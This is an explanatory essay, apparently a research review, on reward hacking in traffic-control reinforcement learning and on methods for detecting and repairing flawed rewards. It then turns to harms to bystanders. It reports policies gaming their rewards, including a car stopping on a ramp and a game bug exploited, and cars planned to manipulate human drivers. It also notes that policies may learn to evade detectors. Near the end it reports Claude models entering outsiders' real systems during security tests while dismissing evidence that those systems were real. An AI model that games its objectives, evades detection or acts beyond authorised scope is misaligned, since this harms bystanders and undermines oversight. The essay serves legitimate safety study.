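Drivers of the controlled cars can also affect the results, because a reward can influence traffic only while they leave the controller on. According to Lee and colleagues, the controllers were active more often on the second day partly because drivers had become more comfortable with them and partly because the cars received traffic information more reliably.

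### When simulated drivers are too gentle

Real drivers also accelerate and brake harder than drivers in most simulations. *EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) compared 172,000 accelerations from the I-24 camera data with those of simulated IDM drivers. In the simulation, 92% were between −0.5 and 0.5 m/s², compared with 68% on the real road, where some reached 3 m/s² in either direction.

They then added sudden accelerations or decelerations to simulations of a ring and a bottleneck, with 10 to 30 per human-driven car every six minutes. Under these conditions, earlier controllers became less safe, less efficient and less stable, and sometimes did worse than traffic with only human drivers.

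The test may be harsher than real traffic. Poudel and colleagues drew the strength of each disturbance uniformly from −3 to 3 m/s², so only about 17% fell within the range that contained 68% of the recorded accelerations. The cars drove normally between disturbances, so the overall difference from real traffic is smaller. Even so, a controller that works only when drivers accelerate and brake gently is a poor choice for a real highway.

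Their solution was to predict how congestion would develop and include the prediction in the reward. For efficiency, the basic reward was

$$r = 0.75\,v^* - 2\,\lvert a\rvert$$

with extra penalties for accelerating in congestion and for braking as congestion cleared. On the ring, $v^*$ was based on the average speed of all the cars. At the bottleneck, it was only the controlled car's own speed.

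Poudel and colleagues trained policies for efficiency separately from those for safety and stability because these goals conflict. They report improvements of up to 54% in efficiency, 66% in safety and 97% in stability. These are the best results across different measures and traffic conditions, so no single policy achieved all three.

The controllers for I-24 were partly protected from this problem because the lead car in each training simulation replayed a real drive. But the cars behind it followed the IDM, and they burned most of the fuel counted in the reward. If real drivers brake later or accelerate harder than the IDM does, the savings could be quite different from those in the simulation.

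Random disturbances also don't account for how drivers might adapt to controlled cars. Over several months, people who learn that certain cars always leave room might cut in front of them more often, and a one-week test would probably miss this.

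## Can a flawed reward be caught or repaired?

A designer can catch some flaws before training anything by imagining two ways a drive could go, deciding which is better, and calculating whether that one earns the higher reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) includes this comparison among eight "sanity checks" and tries them on rewards from 19 papers about training a self-driving car.

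Nine of these rewards allowed a comparison between a car that crashes halfway to its destination and one that stays safely parked. Seven of them gave the crash a higher score.

### Checks on paper

The same comparison shows that the average-speed reward is flawed. In the earlier ramp example, stopping scored higher than merging, although the ramp driver lost about four times as much time by stopping as everyone else saved. Most people would choose to merge.

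A designer can calculate the reward for a stopped car in a few minutes, but has to think of that case first. Knox and colleagues' example of a parked car is a useful prompt, because a designer can always ask what reward a car would get for doing nothing.

Another check is to list the outcomes people care about and look for any that are missing from the reward. A reward based on average speed leaves out trip times, fuel, comfort and time spent waiting to enter the road. Knox and colleagues treat a missing outcome as a warning to investigate further. The omission matters most when the controller can raise its score by making that outcome worse, as it can with the ramp driver's trip time.

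They also calculate how much risk a reward tolerates. Let $G$ be the total reward for a drive, and find the chance of success $p$ at which driving and staying parked score the same:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

A reward that makes driving worthwhile at a low $p$ allows many crashes. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would make driving worthwhile for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does.

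When the reward at the ramp is average speed, this calculation has no solution. Standing still scores higher than a successful merge, so no chance of success is high enough to make merging worthwhile. The check works better on Yan and Wu's reward for intersections, where one collision cancels out five departures. Under that weighting, a policy that let 100 more vehicles through each hour could cause 19 more collisions and still score higher. The weighting may be good enough for training in a simulator, but a city would not accept it as a statement of its goals.

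One objection to a realistic crash penalty is that a car early in training could learn never to drive at all. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves, so that the final reward has the intended tolerance for risk.

Reward shaping, as in Flow's penalty for short gaps, is another common problem. At least 13 of the 19 papers used it, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. Knox and colleagues recommend writing the true reward separately from any shaping and reporting both totals, so readers can see whether the shaping helped.

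They also asked researchers how they designed their rewards. All eight teams that replied had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. A reward designed this way may work only with the algorithm and amount of training used to test it. At the ramp, for example, a team that tested only small neural networks would have had no reason to replace average speed in the reward.

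If a trained car behaves badly, a designer can check whether the reward is to blame. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the recorded drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the total reward for the two versions. If the ramp car earns more by stopping than by merging at the next gap, the reward encourages stopping. If it earns less, the training probably failed.

### Keeping a record after deployment

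These checks cover only what a designer thinks of at the time. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that developers keep updating while a system is in use. It records what the system optimises, why the developers chose that goal, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong.

Gilbert and colleagues argue that describing a model once is not enough, because its effects change as people respond to it and developers retrain it. They cite Los Gatos, California, where routing programs congested suburban roads by recommending a shortcut that could not handle the added traffic.

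Their appendix includes an example report about traffic control with Flow. The deployment is hypothetical, so it illustrates the format but is not evidence that such reports prevent harm.

For the highway merge, a report could state the assumption that faster traffic means shorter trips and list longer trips for ramp drivers as evidence against it. The report could also require the operator to check those trips whenever it retrained the policy or used a larger network. This would catch the stopped car only if the operator measured ramp trips separately and had to act on the result.

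### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Sometimes nobody measures the outcome that matters, or knows what it is. Pan and colleagues therefore tested whether a computer could detect a harmful policy from its actions alone. Their detectors compare the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, which a person has judged acceptable, though not necessarily the best.

For the traffic cases, they ran each unknown policy five times. Every ten steps, they took the situation its cars were in and calculated how likely each policy was to choose each acceleration. They measured the difference between the two sets of probabilities in two ways, one of which is the Hellinger distance:

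$$H = \frac{1}{2}\int \bigl(\sqrt{p(a)} - \sqrt{q(a)}\bigr)^2\,da$$

Here $p(a)$ and $q(a)$ are the probabilities that the two policies give to acceleration $a$. The result is 0 if the policies behave identically and 1 if they never choose the same action. With only two actions, if one policy accelerates 90% of the time and the other 10%, the result is 0.4. The other measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, also rises as the probabilities differ more.

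Each detector combined these differences into one suspicion score, using either their average or their range (the largest minus the smallest). The table shows how often a randomly picked harmful policy scored higher than a randomly picked acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Case | Harmful policies | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
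| Merge, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only nearby | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, average speed | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

The detector based on average Jensen–Shannon divergence did best at the bottleneck, but it did little better than guessing on the average-speed reward, which produced the stopped ramp car. Using the range of the divergence worked better on that reward. One possible reason, which Pan and colleagues did not test, is that an average can hide a large but brief difference. If a harmful policy differs from the trusted one by 0.4 in 5% of situations and matches it in the rest, its average difference is 0.02 and its range is 0.4. A harmless policy that always differs by 0.05 would look more suspicious on average, even though its range is zero.

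The high scores also come from very few policies. The bottleneck had nine harmful policies and three acceptable ones, which makes only 27 pairs of one harmful and one acceptable policy. The detector ranked 24 of them correctly, or 88.9%. Leaving out the policies that were hard to classify probably made the task easier too.

Another measure, the F-1 score, combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful policies caught. For the merge with wrong weights, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best settings. A detector that flagged every policy would get the same score, because seven of the ten were harmful.

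A more basic limitation is that a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. A controlled car that smooths out a traffic wave may drive very differently from one that drives acceptably. A detector is therefore more useful for choosing which policies a person should inspect than for rejecting policies automatically. Pan and colleagues also warn that if training penalises a policy for setting off the detector, the policy may learn to evade it.

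In a simulator, measuring commute times would reveal the stopped ramp car more reliably than a detector would. Detectors are more useful for harms that nobody has thought to measure.

### Staying close to human driving

A designer can also use a reference policy during training, by penalising the controller when it strays too far from that policy's known behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* bases this method on a definition of reward hacking. Under this definition, hacking occurs when the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, $\rho$, while the reference policy is driving, but a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

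The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as one that encourages cars to lengthen trips. The reference policy, which imitates human driving in the traffic case, provides a clear threshold for harm. A policy counts as reward hacking only if it makes trips worse than they were under the reference policy, so one that shortens trips only slightly is disappointing but isn't reward hacking.

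Suppose training raises the proxy reward by $G_{\text{proxy}}$, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The paper proves that the gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is at least

$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\Bigl(G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\Bigr), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\mu(x)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)} - 1$$

Each $x$ pairs a situation with the action taken in it. The terms $\mu(x)$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}(x)$ are the shares of time spent there under the new policy and the reference policy, with later moments counting for less. The quantity $\chi^2$ is zero if these shares are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends a lot of time on pairs that are rare under the reference policy.

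Suppose human-like cars stand still on the ramp 1% of the time, and ignore all other differences between the policies. If the new policy stands still there 5% of the time, $\chi^2$ is about 0.16. If it does so 50% of the time, $\chi^2$ is about 24. With a correlation of 0.6, the proxy reward would have to rise by more than 0.32 standard deviations in the first case and 3.9 in the second before the formula guaranteed any improvement. If human-like cars never stood still there but the new policy sometimes did, the formula would not guarantee an improvement however much the proxy reward rose.

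Training therefore maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty that grows with $\chi^2$. The researchers cannot calculate $\chi^2$ directly on a complicated road, so they train a second neural network to distinguish the new policy's driving from the reference policy's. The penalty is larger in situations where this network can distinguish them more easily.

A simpler alternative is to penalise only differences in the action chosen at each moment. But small differences can add up. A car that brakes slightly more than a human driver at every step may soon be standing still, a situation the human driver would never have reached.

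The table adds results for two of the penalties to the earlier ramp results, again as medians over five training runs. The true reward is negative because it counts total commute time as a loss.

| Training | True reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Average speed, no penalty | −57,380 |
| Imitation of human driving | −2,280 |
| Average speed, penalty on actions ($\chi^2$) | −1,290 |
| Average speed, penalty on situations and actions ($\chi^2$) | −1,150 |
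| Commute time | −930 |

Training with the best penalty produced about 84% of the improvement over human-like driving that training on commute time itself produced. The simpler penalty on actions produced about 73%, so most of the benefit at this merge came from staying close to human driving in some way. One version, which compared only situations and used a different measure of distance, was unreliable. Its median was similar, but its standard deviation between runs was 22,600, so at least one run probably went very badly.

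These results make the penalty look a little better than it is, because the researchers tried several strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward that well could train on it directly. The recommended strength also depends on $\rho$, which can't be calculated without knowing the true reward.

A strong penalty could prevent useful behaviour along with the harmful kind, because controlled cars are meant to drive differently from people. On the ring, for example, one car removed the wave by leaving gaps that human drivers would have closed. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only the total, so some drivers could still have longer trips than they would with human driving.

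### Preparing for the worst true reward

In April 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed training against the whole set of possible true rewards. They consider every reward whose correlation with the proxy is $\rho$ under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best if the true reward is the least favourable of these. In the same units as before, the policy's gain in the worst case is

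$$G_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \rho\,G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - G_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

A policy has to change its behaviour to earn more proxy reward, so the formula subtracts $G_{\text{proxy}}^2$ from $\chi^2$ and counts only the rest of the change against the policy.

This gives a more accurate estimate of the worst case, but it does not increase the number of policies known to be safe. Both formulas guarantee an improvement under exactly the same condition:

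$$G_{\text{proxy}} > \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}$$

For example, if $\rho$ is 0.6 and $\chi^2$ is 0.25, the proxy gain must exceed 0.4. At a gain of 0.45, the earlier formula guarantees a true gain of 0.08 and the newer one guarantees 0.10. The difference can still affect which policy results from training.

Liu and colleagues also found that the earlier method's second neural network received too little training to recognise some unfamiliar situations, so the policy still entered them. More training greatly reduced the time the policy spent in situations that the reference policy had never reached.

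They made another version for designers who know which outcomes could matter but not how much. It treats the true reward as a weighted sum of listed features, such as speed, acceleration and gaps, and prepares for the weights under which the policy would do worst. A designer can read these weights to see which outcome a policy is most likely to neglect. But this version did worse when the reward used for testing included a feature missing from the list. In the traffic case, that feature was commute time, which average speed had replaced.

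To test the policies more broadly, Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 possible sets of weights at each of several levels of correlation. In traffic, their main method scored higher and more consistently than the earlier one over a wide range of correlations. They describe their policies only as competitive on the actual true reward. Their method therefore protects better when the goal is unknown, but it may not shorten trips any further.

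The researchers chose the assumed correlation $\rho$ without using the true reward. For traffic they used 0.3, the value whose policy had the best worst-case result, but they say there is no principled way to choose $\rho$. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the policy may be less safe than the formula suggests.

### Asking which run was better

A penalty leaves the flawed reward in place and limits how far the controller can exploit it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the reward itself by comparing pairs of runs. They write the repaired reward as

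$$R_{\text{repaired}} = R_{\text{proxy}} + g$$

where $g$ is a correction that a neural network calculates at each step. It starts at zero, and the method then repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run that policy and a reference policy in the simulator.
3. Ask which run is better in each pair, with one run from each policy.
4. Adjust $g$ so that the repaired reward agrees with the answers, and train again.

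The reference policy helps because it makes different mistakes from the policy it is compared with. If a policy always stops on the ramp, two of its runs will look much alike, and comparing them would not show that merging is better. Comparing one of those runs with human-like driving shows the problem at once.

To fit $g$, the method assumes that the chance of preferring run A to run B depends on the difference between their total rewards:

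$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

In a simplified example, each run's score is its average speed, which is 19.05 when the ramp car stops and 18 when it merges. The formula gives a 74% chance that a person will prefer stopping. If people choose merging instead, the reward needs a correction. Lowering the score for stopping by 3 gives an 88% chance that a person will prefer merging.

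Raising the score for merging by 3 would fit the answers equally well, but it could cause a new problem. The correction might reward everything the reference policy did in that run, and the controller would learn to copy it instead of looking for something better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discourage this with two extra terms in the loss, the quantity that fitting tries to minimise:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\bigl(g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\text{better run})^2$$

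$L_{\text{pref}}$ is large when the repaired reward ranks pairs of runs differently from people. For pairs that the original reward ranked correctly ($D^+$), the loss penalizes any change to either run's reward. For pairs it ranked wrongly ($D^-$), the loss penalizes changes only to the better run's reward, so the easiest repair is to lower the worse run's reward. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink as correctly ranked pairs accumulate, so the method can still raise a reward that was too low.

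For the highway merge, each round used 19 runs from each policy, which made 361 pairs. The repaired reward led to better policies than human-like driving, but the method only matched ordinary preference learning, which builds a reward without using the designer's version. Traffic was the only one of four test environments where the method did not statistically significantly outperform every alternative in at least one round.

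Starting from average speed therefore saved few comparisons, if any, although the repair method gave steadier results from one round to the next. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also trained policies on the repaired reward for longer, and in traffic they did as well or better. This is encouraging because longer training is more likely to expose a remaining flaw. But in their blood sugar simulation, much longer training eventually made the results worse.

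A program, rather than people, compared the runs. It chose between them using the true reward, which was based on the average commute time of all vehicles, and made some random errors. The experiment shows that the method can recover a goal from answers that mostly follow it, but people's answers may not follow it so closely. A person could easily notice a car stuck on the ramp, but would find it much harder to tell whether a hundred other trips were two seconds shorter on average.

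The answers would also depend on whom the researchers asked. In the example with 21 cars, stopping the ramp car saves each of the 20 highway drivers about 3 seconds. If each driver preferred the run that made their own trip shorter, 20 of the 21 would choose the run that left the ramp driver waiting. Collecting more answers from the same drivers would only increase the statistical confidence in that result.

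Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes error-free answers and a comparison of every possible pair of runs, which their experiments did not have. It also doesn't guarantee the best policy, because once a controlled car consistently does better than the reference policy, comparing the two may no longer show how the car could improve.

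### Rewards drafted with language models

Each round of repair requires training a new policy, which is slow. In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues described EARS, a method that produces a reward without running a simulator or a real car. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss which goals could matter, drop any that a program could not measure from the available observations, and write code for the rest.

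The method then generates pairs of summaries of hypothetical runs. One summary might have a high average speed and many short gaps, and the other a lower speed and fewer short gaps. The summaries in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make the choice between them easier. A person or a language model chooses the better summary in each pair, and the method uses these choices to calculate how much weight each feature should have.

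To test the new reward, the researchers rank 500 simulated runs by it and by a target reward, then score how well the rankings agree. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed. Direct prompting, the alternative in the table, asks a language model to write the whole reward. In these tests, a language model makes the choices for EARS after reading a description of the target.

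| Target reward | Description of the target | Direct prompting | EARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | Realistic | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average speed | Very detailed | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Desired speed, gaps and acceleration | Realistic | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| Desired speed, gaps and acceleration | Very detailed | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The high scores are all for plain average speed, the reward under which a car learned to stop on the ramp. They show that a language model can turn a description of this goal into code, but not that the goal is good. With the very detailed description, direct prompting reproduced the flawed reward's ranking perfectly.

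The other target is Flow's merge reward with an added penalty for acceleration. It doesn't include commute time either, so even a perfect score would not show that a method protects ramp drivers. Both methods scored low, so neither captured this more complicated goal well. EARS did much better on the researchers' blood sugar task, where it scored between 0.84 and 0.95.

A conversation about goals could still help a designer notice a missing outcome, much as Knox and colleagues' checklist does. But if the models never include commute time, or drop it because it isn't in the observations, the invented runs won't differ in commute time, and comparing them can't reveal that it matters.

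Agreement between rankings is also weaker evidence than it seems, because average speed looked like a good measure until a controller optimised it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues chose not to train policies on the new rewards because it would have taken too much computation. A more informative test would use commute time as the target, train a policy on the reward the language models produced, and check whether the ramp car merged.

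## What carries over to other AI systems that act among bystanders?

A bystander is someone affected by a system who doesn't use it and didn't set its goal. In mixed autonomy, most bystanders are human drivers near a controlled car. When a controlled car learned to stop on a ramp, its passenger would have been a user, and the drivers stuck behind it would have been bystanders.

*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for AI assistants. The principal is the user whose goals the assistant should serve. Non-users do not operate the assistant, but it handles information about them, senses them or affects them through its actions. The paper reviews 58 studies and records 123 roles that other people played in reported risks. Only 23 belonged to people involved indirectly, such as someone talking near a microphone,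 while 41 belonged to people who dealt with someone else's assistant, for example in a negotiation. The review counts the second group as directly involved, although many of them would be bystanders in the sense used here.

### People missing from the objective

If a reward leaves some people out, harming them does not lower the system's score. The controlled cars that kept other drivers off the road scored well because their reward measured the average speed of only the cars already on it.

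Pan and colleagues also ran a pandemic simulation with the same structure as their traffic tests. A policy set the strictness of social-distancing rules for a simulated population based on Austin, Texas. Its reward included public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger neural network tightened the rules earlier than the smaller one, before the public could see much sign of illness. This kept intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward, which included political cost, fell.

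Whether this policy was worse is debatable, because the answer depends on how much weight political cost deserves. The ramp case is clearer, since few people would defend leaving a car on a ramp indefinitely.

### Small groups inside an average

With any total or average, small gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for one, as they did at the ramp. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) compares an average with two alternatives in a small grid world where several agents want to play with a doll, and one agent decides where to leave it for the others. When that agent's reward includes the others' average prospects, the best policy is to leave the doll close to most of them. When the reward includes only the worst-off agent's prospects, the best policy is to leave the doll where the farthest agent has the shortest distance to travel. A third reward penalises making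 anyone worse off but gives no credit for helping, so the agent leaves the doll where it found it.

### A car that plans around your reaction

Controlled cars can also raise their reward by changing how people drive. In most of the traffic studies, a learning algorithm discovered this by trial and error. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, made it an explicit part of the car's planning. In simplified form, the car solves

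$$a_R^* = \arg\max_{a_R} R_R\bigl(a_R,\,g(a_R)\bigr), \qquad g(a_R) = \arg\max_{a_H} R_H(a_R,a_H)$$

Here $a_R$ is the car's planned series of actions and $a_H$ is the human driver's. $R_R$ and $R_H$ are their total rewards, and the researchers estimate $R_H$ from examples of human driving. For each plan, the car predicts that the driver will choose the response $g(a_R)$ that maximizes $R_H$, and it then chooses the plan with the highest predicted $R_R$.

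The car uses the driver's reward only to predict what the driver will do. If a plan delays the driver by ten seconds, the delay doesn't lower the car's own reward, $R_R$, unless $R_R$ also includes the driver's time.

The controlled car merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, blocked two lanes to move them into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so they would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. A study with real people suggested that the car could influence them as intended.

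Some influence is an ordinary part of driving. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes a car nudging into a lane so that others slow down, and proposes using such effects to make traffic safer. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) applies them to make better use of the road, but acknowledges that optimising a car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human driver.

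*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) defines influence as robot behaviour that changes what a person does and increases the robot's reward, whether or not the person benefits. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a simulated car for slowing down a human driver without colliding. Forty-five people online chose whether to yield or pass, and ten others drove a simulator with a steering wheel. Each participant met the car 36 times.

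At first, the car often slowed people down. By the end, the online participants passed it more often and the drivers made more progress along the road. The exception was the roundabout, where the online participants rarely yielded even at the start. The planner used a fixed model of how people respond.

Sagheb and colleagues then developed a planner that accounts for people adapting, and it maintained its influence better in a driving study with 20 people. This makes the car more effective, but adapting is also how bystanders escape influence they don't want. The longer the influence lasts, the more it matters whether the reward includes the other driver's interests.

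A car may also influence people just to learn about them. *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (Sadigh, 2017) describes a planner that acts to provoke a reaction and uses the reaction to estimate a person's driving style. This improves its predictions, and Sadigh warns that robots relying on inaccurate models of people can endanger those people. But the car is also experimenting on drivers who have not agreed to take part.

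### Stronger optimisers

Larger networks learned harmful policies that smaller ones did not learn, both at the ramp and in the pandemic simulation. But greater ability does not always make a flawed reward more harmful. In a video game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while firing as little as possible, although the true objective was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose. But some policies earned a high reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, much as the car on the ramp earned a high reward by staying still.

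### Penalising side effects

A designer can't list every way a system might harm people. Researchers have therefore tried adding a general penalty for disturbing the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the new reward as

$$r - \beta\, d(s;s'), \qquad d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\max\bigl(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\bigr)$$

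where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the system can reach state $x$ from $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S$ is the set of all states. If a robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state with the vase intact. If those make up 40% of all states and were easy to reach before, the penalty is about $0.4\beta$.

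Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of extra goals:

$$\text{penalty}(s,a) = \sum_i \bigl|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\bigr|$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the reward the system could still earn on goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The goals don't need to describe what people want. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, because otherwise a system could disable its off switch without penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on this penalty with one that adjusts during use, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

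Both penalties measure what the system itself can still do. A controlled car that delays the driver behind it may lose none of its own options, so neither penalty necessarily registers the harm. Alamdari and colleagues instead add other agents' prospects to the reward when the system finishes its task:

$$r_{\text{final}} = \alpha_1 r_{\text{own}} + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\,V(s_{\text{end}})$$

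Each $V$ is a possible measure of how well others can do from the final state $s_{\text{end}}$, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weights on the system's own reward and on other agents, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

In a version where two agents act at the same time, both need the same key to finish a job. Each agent loses one point per step, and $\alpha_1$ is 1.

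| Weight on the second agent ($\alpha_2$) | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the weight $\alpha_2$ on the second agent is almost zero, the first agent leaves with the key. By returning it, the first agent would lose 1 point and save the second 90, so a small weight is enough here, and the first agent returns the key once $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which moves 8 points from the first agent to the second without improving the total.

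Giving weight to one bystander's interests can also hurt another bystander. In a different example, an agent that gives high weight to a garden's owner builds a fence around the garden, forcing a third agent to take a longer route. The reward can also discourage a system from finishing, because the system receives the penalty for its effects on others only at the end.

### The stopped car under five baselines

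A side-effect penalty compares the world with a baseline, and its result depends heavily on which baseline is used. Krakovna and colleagues tested three. When the baseline was the starting state, a simulated robot took sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would be an irreversible change. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, the robot rescued a vase from a belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be broken. Stepwise inaction, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, avoided both problems.

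On a ramp, though, doing nothing can be harmful. Suppose a controlled car has stood still for ten seconds with a human driver waiting behind it, where a human in the controlled car's place would have merged at once. Once the car sets off, the waiting driver needs 40 seconds to finish the trip. The penalty is how many seconds longer the waiting driver's remaining trip is than in the baseline.

| Baseline | Remaining trip in the baseline | Penalty after ten seconds | Total penalty over ten seconds |
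|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | 40 s | 0 | 0 |
| Car stands still from the start | 40 s | 0 | 0 |
| Car stands still for the last second | 40 s | 0 | 0 |
| Car drives like a human from the start | 30 s | 10 | 55 |
| Car drives like a human for the last second | 39 s | 1 | 10 |

With the first three baselines, the car can wait without penalty. The fourth penalizes the same lost seconds repeatedly, while the last penalizes each lost second once, so its total penalty equals the driver's actual delay.

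A standing-still baseline could even encourage the car to stay put. In the earlier ramp example, merging delayed 20 highway drivers by a total of 67 seconds. A penalty that counts only losses would include those 67 seconds if the car merged and would be zero if it waited.

The choice of measure also matters. If the penalty depends only on whether the car can eventually reach each state, a stopped car incurs no penalty under any of these baselines, as long as it can still set off later.

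Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a moving car as well. Krakovna and colleagues note that doing nothing on a winding road means crashing, so a car could spill its passenger's coffee without a penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) say that finding a safe baseline for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem. They also point out that almost any action has large effects in a sensitive environment. In dense traffic, a strong penalty might therefore discourage normal driving, while a weak one might allow real harm.

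Human-like driving works better as a baseline at the ramp, as it did when researchers used it as a reference policy. But the designer then has to know that human drivers treat others acceptably there, so even with the penalty, the designer still has to judge what good driving looks like.

### Outsiders in a security test

AI agents can also harm people who have nothing to do with their task. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models entered outsiders' real computer systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Their instructions did not specify which systems were off limits.

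As in the traffic cases, the task gave no explicit weight to the people outside it. Anthropic found that the models pursued their assigned exercises too narrowly, with no sign of other goals. It identified two problems: the models acted recklessly, and they reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the systems were real.

The cause of these incidents is less clear than at the ramp, where simple arithmetic shows why stopping earned more reward. Anthropic could not find a single root cause, and biased reasoning did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs it examined. The incidents therefore support the concern about bystanders, but they do not show that a flawed reward produced the behaviour.

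In a simulated replication, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This complicates the lesson about stronger optimisers, because newer models can behave better if their training changes too. However, 30% is still high, and Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real behaviour.

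Information about bystanders also affected Claude Opus 4.7, which went ahead with an attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised. A traffic policy can't respond to written clues like these because its observation contains only speeds, gaps and other measurements.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Traffic has outcomes that are easy to measure. A designer who notices that a policy delays ramp drivers can include their delay, in seconds, in the reward. Loss of privacy or damage to someone's records has no obvious unit. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales.

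Some harms to bystanders also have little to do with the reward. In a retail test described in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), AI agents changed the wrong customer's account when a search returned that customer first. Showing the agents every matching customer reduced the errors. A new penalty for harming customers might not have helped, because the agents needed better information to tell two people apart.

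Simulated drivers are also unusually simple. Most follow one formula for keeping a safe distance, so researchers can repeat the same situation thousands of times and measure every driver's trip. But the human participants in Sagheb and colleagues' study changed their behaviour within 36 encounters, and people can respond to an AI assistant in many more ways than braking or changing lanes.

A traffic simulator lists everyone affected. Even drivers left out of the average speed are in a queue that researchers can count. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes AI agents that have an owner but constantly interact with other people and may affect third parties. An assistant with access to a mailbox could affect anyone mentioned in it. Alamdari and colleagues' method needs a realistic estimate of what such people want, and they do not explain how to obtain one.

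In one respect, however, side-effect penalties may suit an office assistant better than a car. An assistant that sends no email usually doesn't harm outsiders, so doing nothing is a more sensible baseline than it is on a highway. That baseline still fails when someone is depending on a reply.
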